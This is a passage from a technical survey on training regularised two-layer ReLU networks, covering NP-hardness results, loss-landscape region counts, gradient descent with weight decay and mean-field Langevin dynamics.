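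Ergen and Pilanci regard the architecture as closer to a two-layer network than to a standard three-layer one, and they acknowledge that the norm constraints do not reflect common practice. They conjecture that weight decay may not be the proper way to regularise deep ReLU networks. For deeper networks, they estimate the computational complexity but leave finding the convex program as an open problem.

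Changing the activation can create the same problem in a two-layer network. If each neuron squares its input, the output grows like t³. *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* (2021) derives a convex program for training such networks with a cubic penalty, and proves that training them with ordinary weight decay is NP-hard as λ → 0.

### Which training problems are NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. NP-hardness results concern the worst case over all data sets, and most of those for ReLU networks also concern narrow networks trained without a penalty. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, proved that minimising the squared error of a single ReLU neuron, even approximately, is NP-hard. With two neurons,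 the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. Several groups independently proved related results, as Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) describe in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*.

In those proofs the input dimension grows with the problem. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that training is NP-hard even in two dimensions if the number of neurons k can grow. Their proof encodes a logical puzzle in the data, so that a perfect fit with k neurons exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof requires k < n, because with k ≥ n neurons an exact fit always exists and is easy to find. The result therefore does not contradict the convex program, which can be solved in polynomial time in two dimensions but needs a penalty and a wide network.

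Training a wide enough network is therefore no longer hard without a penalty, but it remains hard with one, because finding an exact fit of small norm is harder than finding any exact fit. Pilanci and Ergen state that a running time exponential in the dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP, but they rely on Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), who studied a small network without a penalty in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*. For wide penalised networks, Wang and Pilanci (2023) proved in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* that coming within about 0.6% of the lowest objective is NP-hard for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), with weight decay. The same holds for finding the smallest weights with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every example, the problem that defines the largest normalised margin. They extended the result to other losses under a condition that the squared error does not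 meet.

The difficulty comes from the dual constraint, because checking it for a given z means searching over all activation patterns. When all labels are equal, this search is a form of Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between them have the largest total weight. In high dimensions, even verifying a proposed certificate of optimality can therefore be intractable.

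Training is much easier on some data sets. If inputs with the same label never have a negative inner product, and inputs with different labels never have a positive one, Wang and Pilanci's method finds the exact optimum in polynomial time, with one neuron per class. The three-point example satisfies both conditions. If only the second condition holds, a randomised algorithm comes within about 25% of the optimum for the hinge loss.

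### Lower bounds that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time (unless P = NP) but does not determine how slow an algorithm must be. To bound the running time more precisely, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, and the hypothesis held that solving it takes time at least 2^(cN) for some c > 0, where N is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

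Several lower bounds for training therefore lost their support. In *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021) used the hypothesis to show that training one ReLU neuron takes time n^Ω(d), which would make brute-force search over ways to split the data essentially optimal. Froese and Hertrich derived a similar bound for four neurons when a perfect fit exists. Goel and colleagues based their running-time bounds for more than one neuron on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which is now also false. All of these bounds concern training without a penalty.

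Neither the NP-hardness results nor the proofs of W[1]-hardness in the two papers by Froese and his co-authors depend on the hypothesis. The W[1]-hardness proofs imply that the exponent of n must grow with the dimension, provided that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are different. The hypothesis would have implied that they are different, so its failure removes one reason to believe this but does not refute it.

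The refutation also does not provide a faster way to train networks. Fortnow notes that a bound can still be true when the hypothesis it rests on is false, and that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

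### Gradient descent on the original problem

The convex program gives the global minimum of the regularised objective, but gradient descent on the network's weights may not reach it. Kim and Pilanci partly address this gap by showing that, for Gaussian data, if training converges to a stationary point and changes only a randomly chosen minority of the initial activation patterns, the final objective is within the same logarithmic factor of the minimum. They support the condition on activation patterns with experiments and an earlier lemma about SGD from random starting weights. That condition is doubtful over long runs with weight decay, because Wei and colleagues observed that activation patterns switch often in penalised networks.

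Training can also miss the optimum when the network is wide enough for the two minima to agree. In the three-point example, a network with two neurons can represent the optimum, but it also has local minima where both incoming weights are positive. At these minima, the network outputs zero at the input −1, and its objective is 0.599 instead of 0.194. Pilanci and Ergen saw this kind of failure when they trained networks on five points with SGD, ten times at each of three widths. With 8 neurons, more than the 6 their theorem requires, SGD got stuck at local minima. More runs reached the optimum with 15 neurons, and still more with 50.

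## Two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network may not reach the regularised minimiser that the convex program finds. Its success depends largely on the neurons' initial activation patterns. A randomly initialised network can need far more width to include the right patterns than to fit the data. If the initial weights are very small, even unlimited width may not be enough. The main positive result assumes that a small target network generated the data, and it uses a specially designed algorithm.

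### Counting activation regions

Boursier and colleagues study this problem in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*. Their objective is the one from the last section, up to a factor of 2, with the squared errors averaged over the n examples.

The space of weights can be divided into activation regions, within which every neuron keeps the same activation pattern and the same sign of its outgoing weight. One neuron has q = 2P possible combinations of pattern and sign, where P is the number of activation patterns in the convex program. A network of width m therefore has q^m regions, a finite number because q is at most of order min(n^d, 2ⁿ).

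Their first theorem states that, for every λ > 0, if m ≥ q ln((n + 1)/ε), then all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a global minimum, possibly on their boundary, and no spurious local minimum. A 2025 version of the paper, *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay*, described this landscape as free of spurious minima. The revised version claims only that such minima are rare, which is what the theorem proves.

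The proof starts from a fact about the convex program: some regularised minimiser has at most n + 1 non-zero neurons, each with a different combination of pattern and sign. A region with at least one neuron for each of these combinations contains the minimiser, since the surplus neurons can have zero weights. The region also has no spurious local minimum, because once each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights balance, the objective within the region is a convex function of the products aⱼuⱼ. Moving these products in a straight line towards the minimiser therefore lowers the objective from any point that is not optimal.

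The remaining step is the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to complete a set. Picking a region at random means drawing one of the q combinations independently for each neuron. The chance that m draws miss a particular combination is (1 − 1/q)^m, which is at most e^(−m/q). The chance of missing at least one of the n + 1 required combinations is therefore at most (n + 1)e^(−m/q), which is below ε at the stated width.

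In the three-point example with inputs 1, 2 and −1, q is 4 and the minimiser needs two of the four combinations. An eighth of the regions contain it with two neurons, 89% with 10, and over 99% with 20. But q grows quickly with the dimension. For 300 examples in general position in 10 dimensions, q is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ neurons for 99% of the regions to contain the minimiser.

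### Why a penalty raises the required width

Without a penalty, a width of about n/d is enough to make spurious minima rare when training on n examples in d dimensions (30 neurons for n = 300 and d = 10). Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) proved this for almost every data set in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, provided the width also exceeds a term of order log(n/(εd)).

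As in the kernel argument for very wide networks, J is the matrix of output derivatives and r is the vector of errors. At a stationary point of the unpenalised loss, Jᵀr = 0. If J has rank n, r must be zero, so the point is a global minimum. Random activation patterns usually give J full rank once there are about as many incoming weights as examples. With a penalty, the stationarity condition becomes Jᵀr = −nλw, and full rank no longer guarantees that the point is a global minimum.

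The penalty also leaves a much smaller set of global minima. Eshima and Yamada (2026) show this in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* for networks without bias terms and one-dimensional inputs of both signs. Minimising the unpenalised squared error imposes two equations on the network's 2m weights, so the set of global minima has dimension 2m − 2. The penalty also requires each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to have equal size, which lowers the dimension to m − 2. In the three-point example with two neurons, the unpenalised minima form a two-dimensional surface. With λ = 0.1 there are only two minima, which differ by swapping the neurons.

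The two widths are not strictly comparable. Karhadkar and colleagues count all conceivable activation patterns, some of which no weights can produce when the input dimension is below n. Their n/d result also shows that most regions have no spurious minima, but not that those regions contain global minima. They prove both properties for one-dimensional inputs with a bias term, where a width of order n log(n/ε) is enough. In that case q is 4n, so the penalised network needs a width of the same order. The two widths differ greatly only in higher dimensions.

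Other work on unpenalised networks also finds that modest extra width helps. In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) trained networks to match a target network on Gaussian inputs. They showed that adding one neuron turns a non-global minimum into a saddle, under technical conditions that they checked numerically. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied a similar setting and found that a larger share of training paths lead to global minima as the width grows.

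### Orthogonal inputs

Counting regions does not in general determine where training ends, but it does when the inputs are pairwise orthogonal, because a neuron then never leaves its initial activation pattern. Let n* be the larger of the number of positive labels and the number of negative labels. Boursier and colleagues assume that the width m is at least 2, that λ is positive and small enough, and that the incoming weights start from a rotation-invariant distribution such as a Gaussian. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − m·2^(−n*), no limit point of gradient flow is a regularised minimiser, regardless of the size of the starting weights.

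The proof rests on two facts:

- Activation patterns are fixed. Because the inputs are orthogonal, only example k and the weight decay can change u·xₖ. If u·xₖ is negative, the neuron is off at xₖ and only the decay acts, so u·xₖ shrinks towards zero without crossing it. A positive value can fall to zero but cannot become negative.
- Every regularised minimiser has a neuron that is on at all the positively labelled inputs and another that is on at all the negatively labelled ones.

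At random initialisation, each neuron is active on each input with probability ½, independently of the other inputs. The chance that at least one of m neurons is active on all n* inputs is therefore at most m·2^(−n*). With n* = 20 and 1,000 neurons, gradient flow thus has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching a minimiser. If no label is zero, n* is at least n/2, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of examples.

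Fitting the same data is much easier. Boursier and colleagues cite a result by Dana and colleagues that a width of order log n is enough for unpenalised gradient flow to interpolate orthogonal data. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) shows that unpenalised gradient flow can also find a minimum-norm interpolator, in the limit of very small initial weights. This result assumes that some neuron with a positive outgoing weight is initially active on every positively labelled input, and that some neuron with a negative outgoing weight is initially active on every negatively labelled input. Weight decay does not remove the need for such neurons, because it cannot change which inputs a neuron is active on.

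The theorem does not bound how far the final objective is from its minimum, and the difference may be modest. Suppose 20 orthonormal inputs have label 1. A single neuron that is active on all of them can interpolate with squared norm 2√20 ≈ 8.9. If no neuron with a positive outgoing weight is active on more than s of these inputs, any interpolator has squared norm at least 40/√s. Among 1,000 random neurons, about 500 have positive outgoing weights, and the best of them is typically active on 16 or 17 inputs, so the squared norm is at least 8–12% above the minimum. About 65 of the neurons are active on 13 or more inputs, and a combination of these that covered all 20 evenly would be within 24% of the minimum.

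Boursier and colleagues leave the general question open, but expect the norm to be only slightly too large and the network to generalise well. Liang's result that local minima of certain penalised losses have small test error is consistent with this expectation, though it concerns binary classification.

### Small starting weights

Boursier and colleagues prove that extra width does not always help if the starting weights are very small. Their proof covers a family of data sets with n = d examples in d ≥ 3 dimensions. The inputs xₖ are unit vectors close to certain fixed directions, and the labels are yₖ = v·xₖ for a fixed unit vector v. All the labels are positive, so a single ReLU neuron with incoming weights v fits the data exactly.

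Each neuron starts with incoming and outgoing weights of size α, in random directions and with random signs. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. The theorem requires α to be small enough and λ to be at most μα^ε, for a chosen ε of at most ½. With probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, gradient flow then converges to a network that computes the same function as a single neuron. The network's mean squared error is at most λ²/μ, but the network is not a regularised minimiser if its width is two or more.

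Training goes through three phases. In the first, the weights are tiny, so the outputs are close to zero and the errors hardly change. Every neuron that has a positive outgoing weight and is active on at least one training point turns towards the direction of Σ yₖxₖ before it grows. All other neurons switch off and decay to zero. In the second phase, the aligned neurons grow together and turn towards v. In the third, a local PL inequality with a constant of order λ gives linear convergence. The neurons stay aligned throughout, so weight decay never splits them into a combination with a smaller norm.

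Such a combination exists because a ReLU neuron can be on at one training point and off at the others. A small extra neuron like this can supply part of the output at that point, which reduces the main neuron's norm by more than the extra neuron adds. If the inputs lie exactly in the fixed directions, the smallest squared norm of an interpolator is about 1.98, with three neurons, compared with 2 for the single neuron. For very small λ, training therefore ends only about 1% above the minimum of F. If new labels also come from the single neuron v, the sparse network predicts them almost perfectly, and the true minimiser would predict them less well.

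The end point is usually a saddle, because a suitable small perturbation could make a neuron that has shrunk to zero serve as the extra neuron, but gradient flow does not produce such a perturbation.

### Experiments on regions and training paths

Boursier and colleagues also estimated numerically how many regions contain a global minimum. They drew Gaussian inputs, generated labels with a 10-neuron network and set λ = 0.01. For each of five data sets, they picked 100 regions at random and solved the convex problem restricted to each. The share of regions containing a global minimum approached 1 once the width exceeded q, and was small well below that width.

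Below the threshold, at most about 10% of regions had a spurious local minimum. Most of the other regions without a global minimum had their lowest point on a boundary where the objective continued to fall on the other side, so training could move into a neighbouring region. But with orthogonal inputs, almost every region without a global minimum had a spurious local minimum.

The theorem counts every region equally, although random starting weights are more likely to land in a large region than in a small one. Picking regions by drawing Gaussian weights instead gave similar results, and for some data the landscape became favourable at smaller widths. For orthogonal inputs the two ways of picking regions are equivalent, so the negative result holds for both.

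A second set of experiments used networks of width 100, trained with λ = 0.00001 on data from the small-start theorem. Small starting weights led to a single neuron direction and a squared norm close to 2. Large starting weights led to three directions and the global minimum. Results varied for starting weights in between. With α = 1/32, four of five runs ended with two directions and one with a single direction. The successful runs used far fewer than the 409 neurons the theorem requires to cover 99% of the regions for five inputs in five dimensions.

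In a five-dimensional experiment with a small initialisation, the effective rank of the incoming weights, a continuous version of matrix rank, fell within 1,000 steps. With a large initialisation, the network fitted the data after about 1,000 steps, but the effective rank stayed near 5 until about 10 million steps.

### Large starting weights

With large starting weights, the network fits the data before its activation patterns have changed much, so the slow reduction of the norm starts from nearly random patterns. Boursier and colleagues argue that their region count is most informative in this case, but they do not prove that gradient flow then reaches a minimiser. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that gradient descent with weight decay comes close to the minimisers of the training loss L, assuming that these minimisers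 separate the starting point from the region of small weights. The theorem does not determine whether the norm is minimal.

In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the slow phase for one-dimensional inputs with bias terms. They computed the correlation between the network's errors and a neuron's output as a function of the neuron's direction. Neurons turn towards directions where this correlation has a local extremum. Xu and colleagues proved that the angles between neurons in a group near such a direction shrink exponentially, assuming that these neurons keep their activation patterns and have balanced weights, and that the extremum moves slowly. In their main experiment, with 200 neurons and four training points, the training loss was lowest at step 447, but the neurons formed tight groups much later, by step 80,000.

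The theorem does not show that the grouped network is a global minimiser of the regularised loss. When training settles, the correlation at each surviving neuron has size λ/2 in the paper's scaling. By the duality argument for the convex program, a global minimum also requires the correlation to be at most λ/2 in every other direction. The theorem does not establish this bound. In further experiments, the networks ended with more directions than the target function needs.

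### Recovering a target network by halving the penalty

In *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, Zhou and Ge (2024) proved a positive result for data with more structure. The inputs are standard Gaussians in d dimensions, and the labels come from a small ReLU network. Its neurons' directions are well separated and span only r dimensions, with r much smaller than d. A further condition ensures the second-order part of the target function depends on all r dimensions. The loss is an average over the whole input distribution instead of a finite training set, though Zhou and Ge state that polynomially many examples would suffice.

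After subtracting the best linear fit from the labels, their algorithm has three stages:

1. One large gradient step turns the neurons towards the r-dimensional subspace. If the width is at least of order (1/ε₀)^(O(r)), every target neuron then has a trained neuron within an angle ε₀.
2. With the directions fixed, a convex program chooses the outgoing weights under the penalty λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖uⱼ‖. The algorithm then rescales each neuron to balance its weights.
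3. Gradient descent trains all the weights with ordinary weight decay. It runs in epochs, here meaning long stretches of training at a fixed λ, and halves λ after each one.

The proof of the last stage shows that ‖∇F‖² is at least a constant times G⁴/λ², where G is the gap between the objective F and its value at the best network of any width. The bound holds while G is between about λ² and λ^(9/5). It is weaker than a PL inequality, so G falls polynomially in time rather than exponentially, and takes time of order 1/λ⁴ to reach order λ². The minimum of F is of order λ, so the gap is then small even relative to the minimum. After λ is halved, the gap is still of order λ², which for small λ is low enough for the next epoch to begin.

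The training loss at the end of each epoch is also of order λ². It therefore falls below ε after about log(1/ε) epochs, which take total time of order 1/ε². As ε → 0, every neuron either aligns with a target neuron or vanishes. The number of steps is polynomial too, but the step size must be at most of order λ¹²/d³, which is 10⁻¹²/d³ for λ = 0.1.

The penalty is important to this argument. Safran and colleagues proved that, when the trained network has more neurons than the target, the unpenalised loss is not convex and does not satisfy a PL inequality, even very close to a global minimum. One difficulty is that two neurons with the same direction and opposite outgoing signs can cancel. Weight decay shrinks such pairs, which the training loss alone does not do.

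This theorem is compatible with the negative result for orthogonal inputs. In the theorem's setting, the required width depends on the complexity of the target network rather than the number of examples, and the first gradient step moves the neurons towards useful directions, whereas with orthogonal inputs the neurons keep their initial activation patterns.

The middle stage solves a convex program instead of using ordinary training. Zhou and Ge say it is an open problem to prove convergence when both layers train together between the early and final stages. Even without a penalty, guarantees for training both layers from start to finish cover only simple cases. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a network with two hidden neurons and a linear target.

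## Two-layer networks with noise or infinite width

So far, the success of gradient descent on a two-layer network has depended on whether the right neurons exist at the start and remain throughout training. For a very wide network, one can instead track the distribution of the neurons' weights. The regularised loss is convex in this distribution. If the neurons are smooth and bounded, gradient descent with added noise converges exponentially to a global minimum from almost any start. But the noise changes the objective, the minimiser is a spread-out distribution instead of one set of weights, and the proven rate can be too slow to be useful.

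### Convexity in the distribution

Suppose a network's output is the average of m neurons, f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x; wⱼ), where wⱼ contains all d weights of neuron j. If p is the distribution of the neurons' weights, the output is f_p(x) = E_p[φ(x; w)]. The formula still makes sense when p is a continuous density, which describes an infinitely wide network. The regularised objective becomes

G(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_p(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2) E_p‖w‖².

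The output and the penalty are both linear in p, and the loss ℓ is convex in the output, so G is convex in p. In the earlier model with output ab, the weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit the target 1, but their midpoint does not. A network with half its neurons at each of these two points still outputs 1.

Averaging the neurons scales the network's output by 1/m, rather than by 1/√m as in the kernel regime. Neurons then have to move by an amount of order 1 to fit the data, however wide the network is, and a fixed regularisation strength λ does not become too strong as the width grows.

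Training can fail despite convexity in p, because gradient descent moves existing neurons instead of mixing distributions, and those neurons may all get stuck. Noise removes this obstacle by spreading neurons over the whole weight space.

### The Gibbs minimiser

Noisy gradient descent updates every neuron by

wⱼ ← wⱼ − η∇V_p(wⱼ) + √(2ητ) ξⱼ,

where ξⱼ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and the temperature τ sets its strength. The function

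V_p(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(f_p(xᵢ), yᵢ) φ(xᵢ; w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

gives, up to a constant, the rate at which G changes when the network gains neurons with weights w. Without the noise, the update is ordinary gradient descent with weight decay. The limit of infinite width and small steps is called mean-field Langevin dynamics. It is a gradient flow in the space of distributions, and it minimises

F_τ(p) = G(p) + τ E_p[log p(w)].

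The last term is the negative entropy of p, which decreases as p spreads out. It makes F_τ strictly convex, so there is only one minimiser, p*. This minimiser is a Gibbs distribution, p*(w) ∝ exp(−V_{p*}(w)/τ), so its density is positive everywhere and highest where V_{p*} is lowest.

The minimiser p* can be found exactly when each neuron has one weight w and outputs w, and the network is trained on the single target 1 with the squared error. It is a Gaussian with mean 1/(1 + λ) and variance τ/λ. For λ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the network's output is 0.990, as in ridge regression, but the individual weights have a standard deviation of about 3.2. The regularised objective G is 0.055 at p*, eleven times its minimum of 0.005, and almost all of the excess comes from the noise. More generally, G at p* exceeds its minimum by at most order τ log(1/τ), so the noise must be weak for p* to nearly minimise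 G.

The penalty and the entropy together equal τ·KL(p‖γ) plus a constant, where γ is a Gaussian with variance τ/λ. Chen, Cao and colleagues studied this kind of objective in the kernel regime, but the theorems below hold without their large output scale.

### An exponential rate from the log-Sobolev inequality

Two papers independently proved that F_τ converges exponentially to its minimum: Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. Earlier proofs gave no rate or required strong noise. Both papers compare p with the distribution q ∝ exp(−V_p/τ), into which the neurons would settle if V_p stopped changing. The proof has three steps:

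1. The neurons move with velocity −∇V_p − τ∇log p = −τ∇log(p/q). Along the flow, F_τ therefore falls at the rate τ² E_p‖∇log(p/q)‖².
2. Assume that q satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant ρ > 0, meaning that KL(p‖q) ≤ (1/2ρ) E_p‖∇log(p/q)‖² for every p. Then F_τ falls at a rate of at least 2ρτ² KL(p‖q).
3. Since G is convex, G(p) − G(p*) is at most the difference between the averages of V_p under p and under p*. Adding the entropy terms gives F_τ(p) − F_τ(p*) ≤ τ KL(p‖q).

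Together, these show that the gap F_τ(p) − F_τ(p*) shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2ρτt). The log-Sobolev inequality plays the same role here as the PL inequality does for ordinary gradient descent. It must hold with the same ρ for every q that can arise during training.

### The size of the constant

Two standard results give ρ. The first is that a density exp(−U) has constant at least c if the Hessian of U is at least c in every direction. For the penalty alone, U = λ‖w‖²/(2τ), so the constant is λ/τ. The second, due to Holley and Stroock, covers the data term. If a density is multiplied by exp(−ψ) for a bounded function ψ, the new constant is at least exp(inf ψ − sup ψ) times the old one.

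For the logistic loss, |ℓ′| is at most 1. If |φ| is at most K, the data term in V_p/τ therefore lies between −K/τ and K/τ, and Chizat obtains

ρ ≥ (λ/τ) exp(−2K/τ).

For the squared error with average targets of size at most K′, the exponent is −2K(K + K′)/τ. Nitanda and colleagues use a looser form of the perturbation result, which gives a factor exp(−4B/τ), where B bounds |ℓ′||φ|.

With τ = 0.1 and K = 1, Chizat's factor for the logistic loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The factor of Nitanda and colleagues is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for B = 1. Even with Chizat's larger factor and λ = 0.01, the guaranteed rate is 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so reducing the gap a hundredfold could take about 10¹¹ units of time. For the linear neurons in the example, V_p is quadratic and ρ is exactly λ/τ. The same reduction then takes at most 230 units, and this time scales as 1/λ, as in ridge regression.

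The exponential factor allows for the worst case, in which V_p has several valleys and noise must carry neurons over the barriers between them. This takes time exponential in the barrier height divided by τ. Nitanda and colleagues remark that the exponential dependence may be unavoidable in general, but training can be much faster than the bound guarantees. In one of their experiments, 1,000 tanh neurons trained at τ = 0.01 came close to the optimum, even though the factor exp(−4B/τ) is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for B = 1, so the bound does not explain the speed of training. Recent work, such as *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026), still takes its constant from the Holley–Stroock argument.

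Assuming bounded neurons also excludes standard two-layer networks, because a trainable output weight can grow without limit. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved linear convergence for networks with trainable output weights and smooth activations. They needed a specially chosen penalty, similar to weight decay, whose growth compensates for the unbounded neurons.

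### Computing the distance to the optimum

The gap in F_τ (often called the free-energy gap) also controls the distance to p*. Convexity gives bounds on both sides:

τ KL(p‖p*) ≤ F_τ(p) − F_τ(p*) ≤ τ KL(p‖q).

Therefore, if the gap converges to zero, p converges to p* in KL divergence. The squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far neurons must move to turn p into p*, is at most 2/(ρτ) times the gap. This bound is weak when ρ is tiny.

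One cannot evaluate the left-hand bound without knowing p*, but the right-hand bound involves only p and q. Nitanda and colleagues showed that, for a finite training set, τ KL(p‖q) is exactly a duality gap. The dual problem assigns one number gᵢ to each example and maximises

D(g) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ*(gᵢ) − τ log ∫ exp(−[(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢφ(xᵢ; w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²]/τ) dw,

where ℓᵢ* is the convex conjugate of the loss on example i, as in the duality gap for linear models. Setting gᵢ to the derivative of the loss at the current output gives F_τ(p) − D(g) = τ KL(p‖q). To compute this, one has to estimate the integral by sampling and the entropy of p from the neurons' positions. Nitanda and colleagues did so for a problem with five-dimensional inputs, and the primal and dual values came close together towards the end of training.

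The two bounds can be far apart. In the linear example with λ = 0.01, if p has the right variance but the wrong mean, the duality gap is 101 times the true gap and τ KL(p‖p*) is 1/101 of it. The factor of 101 is (1 + λ)/λ, the condition number of the corresponding ridge regression.

### Lowering the temperature

Annealing, or reducing the noise during training, can minimise the loss plus the squared penalty, G, which the theorem for fixed noise does not guarantee. Chizat's theorem assumes that ρ is at least a constant times exp(−α*/τ), which holds with α* = 2K for the logistic loss. If the temperature at time t is α/log t for some α > α*, then p approaches the minimiser for the current temperature at a polynomial rate, and G approaches its infimum at the rate log log t/log t.

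The schedule is extremely slow. For K = 1, the temperature falls to 0.1 only after about 5 × 10⁸ units of time, and to 0.01 after more than 10⁸⁶. Faster cooling can fail, since even a schedule α/log t may not converge to the minimum when G is linear in p and α is too small. But faster cooling may still work well in practice. When Chizat lowered the temperature like 1/t in an experiment on matching 10 points on a torus with 50 particles, the results were consistently better than those of noiseless gradient descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima.

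### Finitely many steps and neurons

With a step size η > 0, the gap no longer tends to zero. Nitanda and colleagues proved that after k steps it is at most

δ/(2ρτ) + exp(−ρτηk) × (initial gap),

where δ is of order η. To bring the gap below ε, one therefore needs about log(1/ε)/(ερ²τ²) steps, up to constants. The tiny log-Sobolev constant now enters squared. In the logistic example with K = 1, τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, 1/(ρτ)² is about 2 × 10²¹.

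A finite network adds another error, because its m neurons only approximate p. The first general bounds on this error grew exponentially with training time, which could cancel the benefit of exponential convergence. As *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, later work obtained a bound of order 1/m that holds at all times. In the linear example with 1,000 neurons and τ = 0.1, the output keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.01 however long training lasts, which raises the average training loss by about 0.00005.

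One can also analyse the finite network directly. With small steps, its weights settle into a distribution proportional to exp(−mG/τ), where G is the objective of the m-neuron network. Applying the Holley–Stroock result directly gives a log-Sobolev constant that worsens exponentially with m. Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang (2024), in *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality*, proved a bound that does not depend on m. It requires a convex, smooth loss with bounded slope, such as the logistic loss, and neurons whose output changes at a bounded rate with their weights, such as ReLU neurons with fixed output weights.

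An earlier bound of this kind was doubly exponential in the strength of the data term. The bound of Chewi and colleagues is singly exponential, but its exponent contains a term of order 1/(λ³τ²). For the logistic loss, inputs of norm 1, λ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, this term is about six million before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. A concurrent result by Wang usually gives a smaller bound under more general assumptions on the objective, but it requires neurons with bounded second derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

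*Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) seeks the best possible finite-neuron error when the objective is convex along paths that move the neurons. It leaves open the case that covers neural networks, where the objective is convex only along mixtures of distributions. *Equivalence between N-particle log-Sobolev inequalities and non-linear Łojasiewicz inequalities* (2026) connects the log-Sobolev inequality for N particles to a PL-type inequality for the limiting objective, for a class of mean-field systems.

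### Polynomial time by replacing neurons

Wei and colleagues avoided both the entropy term and the exponentially long training time by using a different kind of noise. Their modified gradient flow continually removes a fraction σ of the neurons per unit of time and replaces them with neurons drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. It applies to infinitely wide networks in which scaling a neuron's weights by c multiplies both its output and its penalty by c². For a given accuracy ε, the regularised objective comes within ε of its minimum at some time before

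(d²/ε⁴) × a polynomial in log(1/ε), the number of examples and the initial gap.

The proof uses the fact that the objective is convex in the distribution of neurons. If the network is not optimal, then either the ordinary flow lowers the objective substantially, or adding neurons in some direction would lower it. The replacement process always supplies a few neurons near that direction, and their weights grow exponentially fast, so even an exponentially small supply becomes large in polynomial time.

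The time bound is polynomial, but the proof takes σ to be exponentially small in d, so a finite network would need exponentially many neurons, about 1/σ, for even one to be replaced per unit of time. The theorem also assumes that the neurons are differentiable, which excludes ReLU, and that the flow has a solution. Wei and colleagues remove the assumption about the flow in a discrete-time version for smoother neurons.

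### Sparse solutions without noise

Noiseless gradient descent can also reach the global minimum if the starting neurons cover all directions densely enough. Chizat (2020), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, studied the problem of minimising

J(ν) = R(∫φ(θ) dν(θ)) + λν(Θ),

where R is a smooth convex loss and ν assigns a non-negative mass to every point of a d-dimensional space Θ, such as the sphere of neuron directions. If a neuron's output scales as the square of its weights, a neuron of length r in direction θ contributes mass r². The total mass ν(Θ) is then the average squared norm, and the method is ordinary gradient descent with weight decay.

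The theorem assumes that the minimiser is unique and non-degenerate. The minimiser must consist of finitely many directions, and the features at these directions and their derivatives must be linearly independent in a suitable sense. Subtracting the correlation between a neuron's output and the training errors from λ gives a function of the neuron's direction. This function must be zero at the minimiser's directions, curve upwards there and be positive everywhere else, which is a strict form of the dual condition in the convex program for ReLU networks.

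Under these assumptions, a PL inequality holds for every ν whose objective is close enough to the minimum, whether ν describes a few neurons or infinitely many. From there gradient descent converges linearly, so the number of steps grows only like log(1/ε), whereas a convex method that divides Θ into a grid needs computation of order ε^(−d). When outputs can have either sign, as in a neural network, the local rate is of order λ for small λ. The linear rate requires the penalty, which makes clusters of nearby neurons contract quickly. In Chizat's experiments, convergence was exponential whenever λ was positive, and faster for larger λ.

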